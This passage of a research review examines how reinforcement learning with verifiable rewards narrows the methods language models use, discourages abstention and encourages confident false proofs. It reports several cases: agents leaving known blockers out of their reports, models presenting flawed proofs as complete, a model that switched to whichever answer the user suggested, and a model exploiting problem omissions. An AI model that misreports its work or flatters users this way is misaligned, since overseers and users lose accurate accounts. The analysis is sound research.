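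The table compares these models with three stages of OLMo-3, an open model that learned first from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by RLVR. The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Entropy of first calculation | Distinct calculation sequences (% of attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
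| Qwen2.5 base | 37.9 | 75.4 | 1.06 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5 after RLVR | 51.0 | 76.0 | 0.74 | 44.4 |
| OLMo-3 after worked examples | 44.7 | 78.1 | 1.19 | 77.0 |
| OLMo-3 after preference training | 50.8 | 78.4 | 1.27 | 78.6 |
| OLMo-3 after RLVR | 61.3 | 82.8 | 1.14 | 76.3 |

RLVR made the Qwen model's attempts much more alike but barely changed how alike OLMo-3's were. Even among the Qwen model's correct answers to grade-school problems, the entropy of the first calculation fell from 0.89 to 0.29, so the narrowing was not only the removal of wrong openings. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model narrowed in the same way.

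RLVR raised OLMo-3's accuracy without much loss of variety. The reason is unclear because the two models differ in their pretraining, data and training algorithms as well as in the order of stages. Imitating long, varied solutions may give a model a wider range of methods to start from. Consistent with this, RLVR on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger one slightly raised the entropy of the first calculation on grade-school problems and slightly lowered it on competition problems.

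Training a model on varied solutions before reinforcement learning may not be enough to preserve that variety. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on four different solutions to each of many Countdown problems. Its solution coverage was 70.9%, compared with 26.8% for the late GRPO model, but its pass@1 was lower, at 33.3% compared with 42.9%. After they applied 500 steps of GRPO to a model fine-tuned this way, the entropy of its responses fell to 0.085. Low entropy doesn't prove that the model had lost the different methods, but it suggests that GRPO was again pushing it towards fewer of them.

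The first calculation matters less in longer solutions. Zhou and Li gave the Qwen RLVR model first calculations that its base model had used but that the trained model never chose itself. From there, the trained model finished correctly in 85.0% of attempts on grade-school problems and 71.3% on MATH-500. In a related Countdown test, its advantage in finishing shrank as more steps remained, so errors after the first calculation also limit what it can solve.

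### When accuracy collapses too

In the experiments so far, variety usually fell while accuracy rose. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that losing variety can eventually destroy accuracy too. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO (a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens) and GRPO with each of two drift penalties. With all five training methods, accuracy on AIME 2026 improved for a while and then fell abruptly.

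Their explanation starts from an unusual definition of a strategy, based on how rollouts respond to training. For each rollout i, let U_i be the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in which to change the parameters to make that rollout more likely. The product

K_ij = U_i · U_j

is positive if reinforcing rollout j also makes rollout i more likely. Two rollouts are neighbours if their K is positive and their K values with every other rollout nearly match. They belong to the same strategy if they have exactly the same neighbours. To check this against ordinary methods, Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro sort correct solutions to MATH-500 problems by method. Pairs that used the same method had much higher K values than pairs that used different ones.

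Their main theorem states that, with high probability, a single strategy ends up with almost all the probability on a given problem. It extends the earlier result that the most common correct method tends to win, and depends on several assumptions:

- The training and test problems come from the same distribution.
- Accuracy stays above 0 and below 1 throughout.
- The rollouts for each update come from the latest model.
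- The learning rate η is far smaller than the clipping range, and the response length L is far greater than 1, far smaller than 1/η, and large enough that L³ is far greater than 1/η.

With a learning rate η of 10⁻⁶ and a response length L of 1,000 tokens, 1/η is 10⁶ and L³ is 10⁹, so the last condition holds. With 100-token responses, L³ equals 1/η and the theorem no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the way rollouts influence one another stays fixed while one strategy takes over.

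A second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy. For a test set of N problems, this minimum is proportional to

m × N^(accuracy − γ)

where m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem had at the start, and γ is the share of problems for which some response would also be the right answer to another problem. Huang and colleagues combine the two results. Training keeps reducing the number of strategies until too few remain to support the model's accuracy, and accuracy collapses.

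The connection between the theorems is the weak part of this argument. The first concerns concentration on each problem, while the second counts strategies across a test set. A model could use one reliable strategy per problem, with different strategies for different problems, and be right every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's repetitive but valid graph colourings look like such a case, although modes in ModeBench are not strategies in this technical sense. The theorem also doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so it can't predict when a collapse will begin. For multiple-choice tests, where most questions share an answer with others, γ is close to 1 and the minimum imposes almost no constraint. Huang and colleagues treat GPQA, a science test with four options per question, as an exception for this reason.

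They also propose a warning signal that is cheap to compute during training, the Mirrored Entanglement Index:

MEI = |Σ v_i|² / Σ |v_i|²

Here v_i is the gradient of rollout i's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores. MEI is about 1 if the rollouts' gradients are unrelated, and 16 if all 16 rollouts in a group have the same gradient. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the level in untrained models. In a GRPO run, MEI crossed it early, well before accuracy fell. The threshold is very sensitive, since for gradients of equal size it corresponds to an average similarity below 0.001, on a scale where identical gradients score 1. An early alarm may therefore show only that training has begun to make rollouts more alike, not that a collapse is near.

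Huang and colleagues developed Mesh Learning to prevent collapse. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each problem, without calculations or answers. The model being trained then makes a separate group of attempts from each description. A penalty compares how much the probability of each method's correct solutions has risen since training began. It holds back methods whose probability is rising faster than the others' and strengthens those that lag behind, but doesn't oppose gains that all the methods share. At test time, the model proposes a method itself.

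With Mesh Learning, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best alternatives, a difference of four problems out of 30. With 128 tries, it led the other trained models by 32.6 points. Using the stronger model's method descriptions without the penalty brought little or no improvement, so the descriptions alone don't explain the advantage.

Some of the gains over the untrained models may come from better formatting. Both main Qwen models scored 13.7% on GPQA before training, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of their responses probably missed the required format or reached the length limit. The starting scores are therefore a poor measure of what the untrained models could do, though these failures don't explain Mesh Learning's lead over other trained models.

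### Does variety matter if the answers are right?

Someone who needs one valid colouring loses nothing if a model always gives the same one. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that having more modes is not inherently better, and that an alternative can pass the checker yet be riskier or more expensive.

Variety can help when the task changes after the model has answered. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four correct answers from each trained model and removed an option, such as a colour or an ingredient. The chance that at least one answer still worked was 20 percentage points higher with Re:Dr than with Dr. GRPO on graph colouring and 10 points higher on PantryPlan, but almost the same on MathIR. This matters when generating new answers is slow or impossible, because otherwise a user can give a reliable model the new constraints and ask again.

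The larger risk is that a model's usual method fails on a problem that a discarded method would have solved. In the PPO run, the model lost methods and stopped solving 33 of the 91 problems it had solved at step 50. But variety can fall sharply with little effect on coverage. After RLVR, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 25 distinct calculation sequences in 256 attempts at a MATH-500 problem, down from 159, while its pass@256 fell only from 96.5% to 95.0%. The model didn't need most of the dropped sequences to solve those problems. Since the base model already solved nearly all of the problems, the test can't show whether harder problems would have required the missing methods.

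## Whether training makes models commit early and answer regardless

In the Countdown experiments, RLVR made models favour a few openings. This resembles early commitment, though a model can start every attempt the same way and still reason at length before it answers. There is little evidence that RLVR makes models answer too fast, since longer chains of thought were one of its first visible effects. There is better evidence that it makes them answer when they should abstain.

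### Longer responses, and pressure to shorten them

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training even though its reward did not depend on length. If checking a step carries no penalty and sometimes catches an error, rewarding correct answers reinforces checking.

The algorithm may also have contributed. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeekMath* averages each rollout's update over its tokens, so it penalizes each token in a wrong 10,000-token rollout only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong 1,000-token rollout. As a result, responses can grow longer without the model searching any better.

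A length penalty can teach a model to commit early on nearly hopeless problems as well as easy ones. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.01. Another 5,000 tokens then increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points. A model that is already 97% likely to be right gets more reward by stopping. So does a model that could only raise its chance from 1% to 3%, and under the usual reward its best move is to guess.

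Developers now try to limit output length. DeepSeek-V4's training included length penalties, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

### Switching too often

Research on early reasoning models found a fault that is almost the opposite of early commitment. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which often change approach with words such as "alternatively". Both models switched more often on harder problems, and more often in wrong responses than in right ones. The paper calls this underthinking because the models drop a line of reasoning before following it far enough. *SmartSwitch* (2025), which used a threshold of 100 tokens to identify underthinking, found the same two patterns on MATH-500. Its tests included models that had learned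 to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

These patterns don't prove that switching causes errors. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and switches 3 times on each easy one and 12 times on each hard one, whether or not it succeeds. If it solves 90% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, its correct answers will average 4.6 switches and its wrong answers 11, even though switching did no harm. Comparing correct and wrong answers to the same problem would be a fairer test.

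*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) gives examples of both faults, chosen from questions on which two models differed significantly over 128 responses each. In three examples, a model reached the correct answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. In another, a model proposed a breadth-first search, a systematic way to explore alternatives, but then presented its first attempt as correct without checking it or trying anything else. This is a clear case of early commitment, but the model was not using a long chain of thought.

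A model might write a long chain of thought but keep returning to an answer it fixed in the first few lines, so neither length nor the number of switches shows when it settles on its final answer. Researchers could test this by cutting the chain at intervals, making the model answer at once, and comparing each result with its eventual answer. Doing this before and after RLVR would show whether training makes the model settle earlier.

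### Why guessing pays

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right receives an average reward of p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) finds the same incentive in the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert knowledge), Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH all give no credit for saying "I don't know". Language models grade the answers on all three and may occasionally give credit for a wrong guess.

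A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

To make answering pay only above a confidence threshold t, the penalty must be t / (1 − t).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above this confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

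Kalai and colleagues propose that a test's instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. They also want mainstream tests to adopt such thresholds, including SWE-bench, which grades software patches as right or wrong. Most earlier work used error penalties only in specialised tests of hallucination.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B abstained more as the confidence threshold for answering in its instructions rose. But the model gave its own confidence too little weight. A 10-point increase in confidence offset only about a 6.6-point increase in the threshold. When the instructions gave no threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence was below 38.6%. That would be the best policy for a test that deducts 0.63 points per error, if the model's confidence matched its accuracy.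 The experiment did not compare the model before and after RLVR, so it can't show where these habits came from.

The usual reward in GRPO gives abstentions the same advantage as wrong answers. The table shows a group of eight rollouts with one right answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions.

| Rollout | Advantage if errors cost nothing | Advantage if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +2.65 | +1.98 |
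| Abstention | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.90 |

Over a whole run, training may still reduce abstention more than it reduces wrong answers. "I don't know" is the same phrase on every problem, so penalizing it on one can make it less likely on all of them, whereas wrong answers vary by problem. A group in which every rollout fails also gives no training signal, so the model doesn't learn to abstain from the problems where it most needs to.

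Penalising errors can lower problem coverage. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a pass@256 of 99.4%. If a correct answer scores 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0, each attempt scores −0.96 on average, so training favours abstention. If the model then abstains so often that only 0.2% of its attempts succeed, its pass@256 falls to 40%, even if it could still solve the problem as often as before when told to try.

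### Training on problems that have no answer

The most direct evidence on abstention comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025). Shi and colleagues used PPO to train four Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They instructed the models to put "I don't know" in the answer box if they didn't know the answer.

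They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 mathematical word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all the aliens are) and 246 problems from their own dataset, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). To build SUM, they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact, making a condition vague or removing the question itself. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the alterations and judged about 87% of them correct.

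After ordinary RLVR training, every model abstained less on all three sets. The headline drop of more than 80% is relative to a low starting rate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, already answered most of the unanswerable word problems before training, when it abstained 30% of the time, and afterwards it abstained 8% of the time.

Some of the drop may come from the answer format. Only a boxed "I don't know" counted as an abstention, so a response that explained the flaw but boxed a number counted as a failure. Ordinary RLVR on problems with numerical answers strongly encourages a model to box a number.

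As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems and rewarded the model for abstaining on them. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training.

| Model | Abstained on word problems (%) | Abstained on factual questions (%) | Abstained on SUM (%) | Correct on AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 55 → 47 |
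| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 57 → 47 |

Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable worked for the three larger models. The smallest needed a higher proportion, and with 30% it abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions. No model trained on the 10% mixture lost more than five points of accuracy on the four other mathematics benchmarks.

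The proportion of unanswerable problems matters because a model that couldn't tell them from answerable ones would have to choose whichever response scored higher on average. If 10% were unanswerable, abstaining would score 0.1 on average and answering would score 0.9 × p, where p is the model's chance of solving an answerable problem. Abstaining would therefore score higher whenever p was below 11%. That threshold rises to 43% with 30% unanswerable problems and to 100% with half. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell only from about 55% to 45% with the 50% mixture, so it must often have recognised which problems were answerable. It could still have learned to abstain on hard problems that it sometimes solves, which pass@k would detect.

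The results on factual questions are harder to interpret. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored as well as one that recognised the unanswerable ones.

A model can also abstain for a bad reason. In one of the study's examples, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The altered problem omits the fact that the numbers start at 1. After ordinary training, the model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After training with SUM, it abstained, reasoning that infinitely many combinations were possible. There are only four, in which the erased number is 7, 21, 37 or 40. The verifier would still reward this abstention, because it checks only the boxed answer.

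### Flawed problems written by mathematicians

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, tested larger models on problems with unintentional flaws. While building a benchmark of new mathematics problems, they rejected some submissions for containing contradictions, lacking necessary assumptions or having no unique answer. They kept 99 of these as a separate test. A response passes only if it recognises that the problem has no well-defined answer as written, so simply refusing to answer fails.

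Each model made three attempts at each problem. The last column gives results on 340 sound problems at graduate or research level.

| Model | Flaw identified, average per attempt (%) | Flaw identified at least once in three (%) | Sound problems solved, average per attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5 | 73.7 | 9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8 | 60.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 61.6 | 26.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 41.4 | 50.5 | 30.4 |
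| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 26.6 | 33.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 5.1 | 8.0 |

None of the eleven models tested averaged above 50% on the flawed problems. GLM-5 did best on them but was among the weakest on the sound ones. It identified the flaw at least once in 73 of the 99 flawed problems, and in about two-thirds of its attempts on those 73, so it could recognise the flaw in many problems but did not do so reliably. All eleven models are older than GPT-6.2, so newer ones may do better.

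Son and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort and gave it five times as many tokens. The share of sound problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the share of flaws it identified fell from 60.6% to 55.6%. The fall amounts to only five problems and could be chance, but we would expect a rise if models answered flawed problems mainly because they stopped thinking too soon.

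Larger models in the Qwen3 family did not consistently find more flaws. The model with 0.6 billion parameters identified 11% of the flaws at least once in three attempts, compared with 5% for the 8-billion model and 28% for the 32-billion model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the models also differ in their other training.

### Obstacles missing from reports

A model working as an agent can also hide a failure by leaving it out of its report. In two tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays from the card that the models knew about the obstacles they omitted, and that most other alignment results were similar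 to GPT-6 Astra's.

The usual reward could encourage such omissions, because a grader who doesn't notice the obstacle may give full marks to a report that leaves it out. But a comparison of two releases can't show that RLVR was the cause. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can report obstacles even when they don't by default.

### One effect or two?

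The loss of abstention and the loss of varied methods are better understood as separate effects, because the reward treats them differently. On a problem with a right answer, any guess usually has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so even a perfect optimiser would stop abstaining. Two correct methods earn the same reward, so developers can fix the loss of methods without changing what they reward. To restore abstention, they have to reward it or penalise errors.

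The remedies can also conflict. Training that encourages abstention can lower pass@k on problems the model rarely solves, while training that raises pass@k encourages attempts that are unlikely to succeed. A model could avoid the conflict by giving its best attempt along with an honest estimate of how likely it is to be right.

Both losses may still spread in the same way, from one kind of problem to another. The ordinary runs in the Hallucination Tax study included no SUM problems, so the tendency to answer must have carried over from ordinary problems to unanswerable ones. In Zhou's account of boundary prompts, updates on easier problems likewise displace rare solutions to harder ones.

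Testing whether the two losses occur together would require measuring both in the same training run. Shi and colleagues tracked abstention and accuracy during training, but not pass@k or the variety of correct solutions. Son and colleagues tested the same models on sound and flawed problems, but only after training and with three attempts per problem.

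## What open mathematical problems show

In mathematics, a model that answers a problem it can't solve gives a confident but false proof. Petrov and colleagues documented this in *Proof or Bluff?* by testing reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Expert graders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about a quarter of the marks and every other model less than 5%, yet the models consistently claimed to have solved the problems.

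Those scores were soon out of date. According to The Sociable, an OpenAI model earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. In 2026, models began to solve problems that no mathematician had solved. Models have also continued to present false proofs with confidence.

### False proofs in the First Proof tests

First Proof is a series of tests in which research mathematicians set problems they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (2026) explains that the tests cover only the last and best-defined stage of research, when the question and its framework are already settled. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems for the first round and gave everyone a week to solve them. The rules barred human mathematical help, but the organisers did not enforce them or grade the entries.

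When the organisers tested AI models on the ten problems, they got confident-sounding proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. One of those two was nearly identical to an existing proof. OpenAI entered an unreleased model that worked with feedback from human experts, and the company thought six of the model's ten solutions were probably correct. Mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one of the six. Across all entrants, models eventually solved over half the problems with varying degrees of autonomy, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

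The organisers ran the second round themselves in June. They chose ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Several public models had failed all ten in half-hour trials. Four systems then had 24 hours and no human help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem, while the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call models many times and check their work. Thirty experts refereed the 39 anonymous submissions.

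Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing proof, meaning one that needed at most minor revisions. Depending on borderline verdicts, ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven problems, and ChatGPT solved four or five.

The referees often saw routine steps worked out in great detail and the hardest steps glossed over. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain it. MiniMax's proofs had similar gaps after training with a lenient judge, but First Proof can't show whether the models behind these solutions learned the habit in the same way. One rejected submission was an attempt to prove the opposite of the correct answer, and most of it was devoted to checking an unnecessary condition. Abouzaid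 told the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding was how hard the solutions are to check.

The test also did little to encourage the systems to admit failure. OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof, and the grading did not penalise false proofs. According to Howlett, a basic model given an unsolved problem will either say it is too hard or invent a solution, and developers build harnesses to make it persist. That pressure discourages models from giving up too easily, but also from admitting when they cannot solve a problem.

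A model may also defend whichever answer the user seems to want. The blog post *Accelerating mathematics* describes a model that "proved" the answer to a question was yes. When the user pointed out a flaw, the model changed its answer to no and "proved" that instead.

The second round also gives some evidence about the breadth of the systems' reasoning. ChatGPT and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built on the same model gave similar solutions to a problem in computability theory. On a geometry problem about folded strips, all four systems followed the outline of one published paper. But on three problems, systems found arguments that differed from the human proofs. One of these, a new approach to a problem about random processes, impressed the referees.

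Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that the unsolved problems tended to be further from existing literature, in subject or in method (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). That pattern fits a model that searches narrowly, but a model that searches widely would also do better where more is already known.

### What happens when false proofs cost points

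The third round, in October 2026, introduced a penalty for false proofs. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with 0 for a blank or a result the system acknowledged was partial. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof has a higher expected score than leaving a blank only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be correct. The table counts a problem as solved if its average score was at least 0.5.

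| System | Main models used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, without a harness | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Siege submitted nothing for five problems. Siege solved three of the five problems for which it did submit answers. A system built on a current model can therefore decline to answer, but this result doesn't show how well Siege judged its own chances. ProofCouncil solved at least four of the five problems that Siege declined, but Siege might still have failed to solve them.

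Humanize had the same incentive to abstain, yet every proof it submitted contained major errors, according to First Proof (2026). The different outcomes suggest that a penalty helps only if the system can recognise its own errors and its developers have built it to act on them. The penalty applied during testing, not training, so the result doesn't show how RLVR with such a penalty would affect a model.

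### Reductions that lead nowhere

A language model can make a failed attempt look like progress even while acknowledging the failure. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers describes this pattern in discussions of open problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. He writes that the model often replies that it has no answer, but then presents a smaller, sharper question as the one the problem now reduces to. This sounds promising at first, but less so after it has happened five times without obvious progress.

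Reducing a problem to another question can be valuable if that question is easier. But the reduction can also leave all the difficulty in one unproved statement, so the remaining gap looks small even though the problem is as hard as before.

Gowers suggests that models lack a "nose", the ability to judge which lines of attack are worth pursuing. One reason is that it is hard to learn from published proofs, which leave out the dead ends and don't show how the mathematician found the solution. Human mathematicians read the same proofs, but they also learn by doing research. A second reason is that a fast model with wide knowledge can try many unpromising ideas, so it has less need to learn which ones to skip.

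RLVR could supply some of the missing practice, because the model learns from its own attempts, including the dead ends. But GRPO reinforces the dead ends in a successful rollout along with the step that worked, and it provides no training signal when every attempt fails. The usual training therefore gives a model little direct information about when to abandon an idea.

Gowers proposes penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends or taking the answer from the literature. A penalty on dead ends might teach better judgement but, like a length penalty, could also teach a model to give up or guess early on very hard problems. Gowers presents the account as an impression from August 2026 and expects models to improve quickly.

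### Forecasts for 100 conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's confidence with its results on open problems. On 12 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and gave each a probability of success. Instances of the same model then worked on the problems until 1 September, with access to the web, computer calculations and parallel reviewers.

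Khaitan and colleagues excluded thirteen entries. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its forecasts, and three did not state a clear true-or-false question. The other two were missing conditions, and the model exploited the omissions to give answers that were correct for the problems as written but did not solve the intended ones. In one of them, setting a parameter to zero made the equation impose no real restriction.

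The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for solved, 0 for unsolved), so lower is better. Giving every problem a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

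The forecasts still contained some information. Their AUROC was 0.714, so a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5. With only nine solved problems, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.52 to 0.91 by a standard approximation. This interval may be too narrow, because five of the nine solutions came from two groups of linked problems, and the solutions within each group used the same kind of argument.

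The ranking could still help a mathematician choose what to attempt. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70.

These results show that the model was overconfident in its forecasts, not that it fabricated proofs. It gave its probabilities before the attempts, so a high number was only a prediction. After the attempts, 75 problems remained open, and the model had made only partial progress on them and claimed no solutions. Other researchers solved the remaining three. For each attempt, the model recorded the smallest remaining obstacle.

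A separate instance had to check each claimed solution before the system accepted it. Khaitan and colleagues don't say how many claims failed that check, so we don't know how often the model produced false proofs. The system as a whole could report failure, but a single unchecked response might be less reliable.

The model was overconfident partly because it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction, similar to those Gowers describes, for a nearly complete proof. It gave itself a 90% chance of solving one problem about minimal surfaces, but ended up with a set of inequalities it couldn't prove. The way it chose the problems may also have inflated the forecasts. If a model's estimates are noisy and it lists only problems above 50%, the list will contain many whose chances it happened to overestimate.

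### Repeated attempts at Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them from Paul Erdős. Models had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%. The other four models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none. These results predate newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

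Bloom chose the conjectures for difficulty and interest, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal, so they were far from a typical sample of open problems. The format also requires a model to formalise its argument in Lean, which may mean proving standard results that Lean's library lacks. A model could therefore score zero because it failed to formalise a correct proof.

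Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups. These attempts are the most direct evidence on whether a leading model can solve an open problem in more than one way.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments among the successes |
|---|---|---|
| #1, on sets whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| #74, on colouring nearly two-colourable graphs | 6 of 6 | 3 |
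| #126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| #548, on trees within graphs | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| #571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Between 60% and 80% of pairs of disproofs of #74 use different arguments, depending on how the six disproofs divide among the three arguments. For #126, the figure is 83%. In ModeBench, two correct answers from a leading model differed only 14–32% of the time. The measures aren't directly comparable, because a long proof has more places to diverge than a short answer, and the set-ups varied. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe their sorting of the proofs as initial and superficial. Still, repetition on simple tasks evidently doesn't mean that a model has only one approach to a hard problem.

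The extra attempts provide little evidence about problem coverage. GPT-6 Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, an average of about three each, and resolved none. If it could solve a given problem in 20% of attempts, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time. Measuring pass@256 on a single problem would cost about $140,000, assuming about $550 per attempt, which is roughly what each failed attempt cost in the benchmark run.

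### One agent with one prompt

OpenAI's results of October 2026 are stronger evidence that a trained model can solve a wide range of new problems. The company released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The paper counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems the model was given.

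Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the October results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. In August, Gowers noted that the most famous results from language models were mostly examples or counterexamples, which suit a system that can try many ideas quickly. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, and they show that models can also prove many general statements.

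According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. Eight months earlier, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos had concluded in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that one prompt isn't enough.

One prompt can still start a very large search. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. That equals 30 to 600 rollouts at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's usual limit of 32,768 tokens. The search may also have followed several lines of reasoning, since Howlett describes the earlier ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as several models combined in an opaque framework. One agent's success may therefore include the kind of repeated sampling that pass@k measures across separate rollouts.

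It is hard to judge from finished proofs how broadly a model reasons. The mathematician Roman Sauer had used an unusual technique that replaces a geometric space with an object from another field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding the technique, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model applied a rare idea in unexpected places, which is a form of breadth, but the solutions don't show whether it had other ways to solve those two problems.

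The results could fit the claim that RLVR only sharpens what the base model can do. Even if training adds no new kind of step, more reliable steps could make long proofs possible in practice, as in the earlier example of the 20-step puzzle. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of its model's success comes from such reliability.

### Breadth from parallel search

OpenAI used a much larger search on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the central idea came from outside, the result is weaker evidence of what the agents could discover for themselves.

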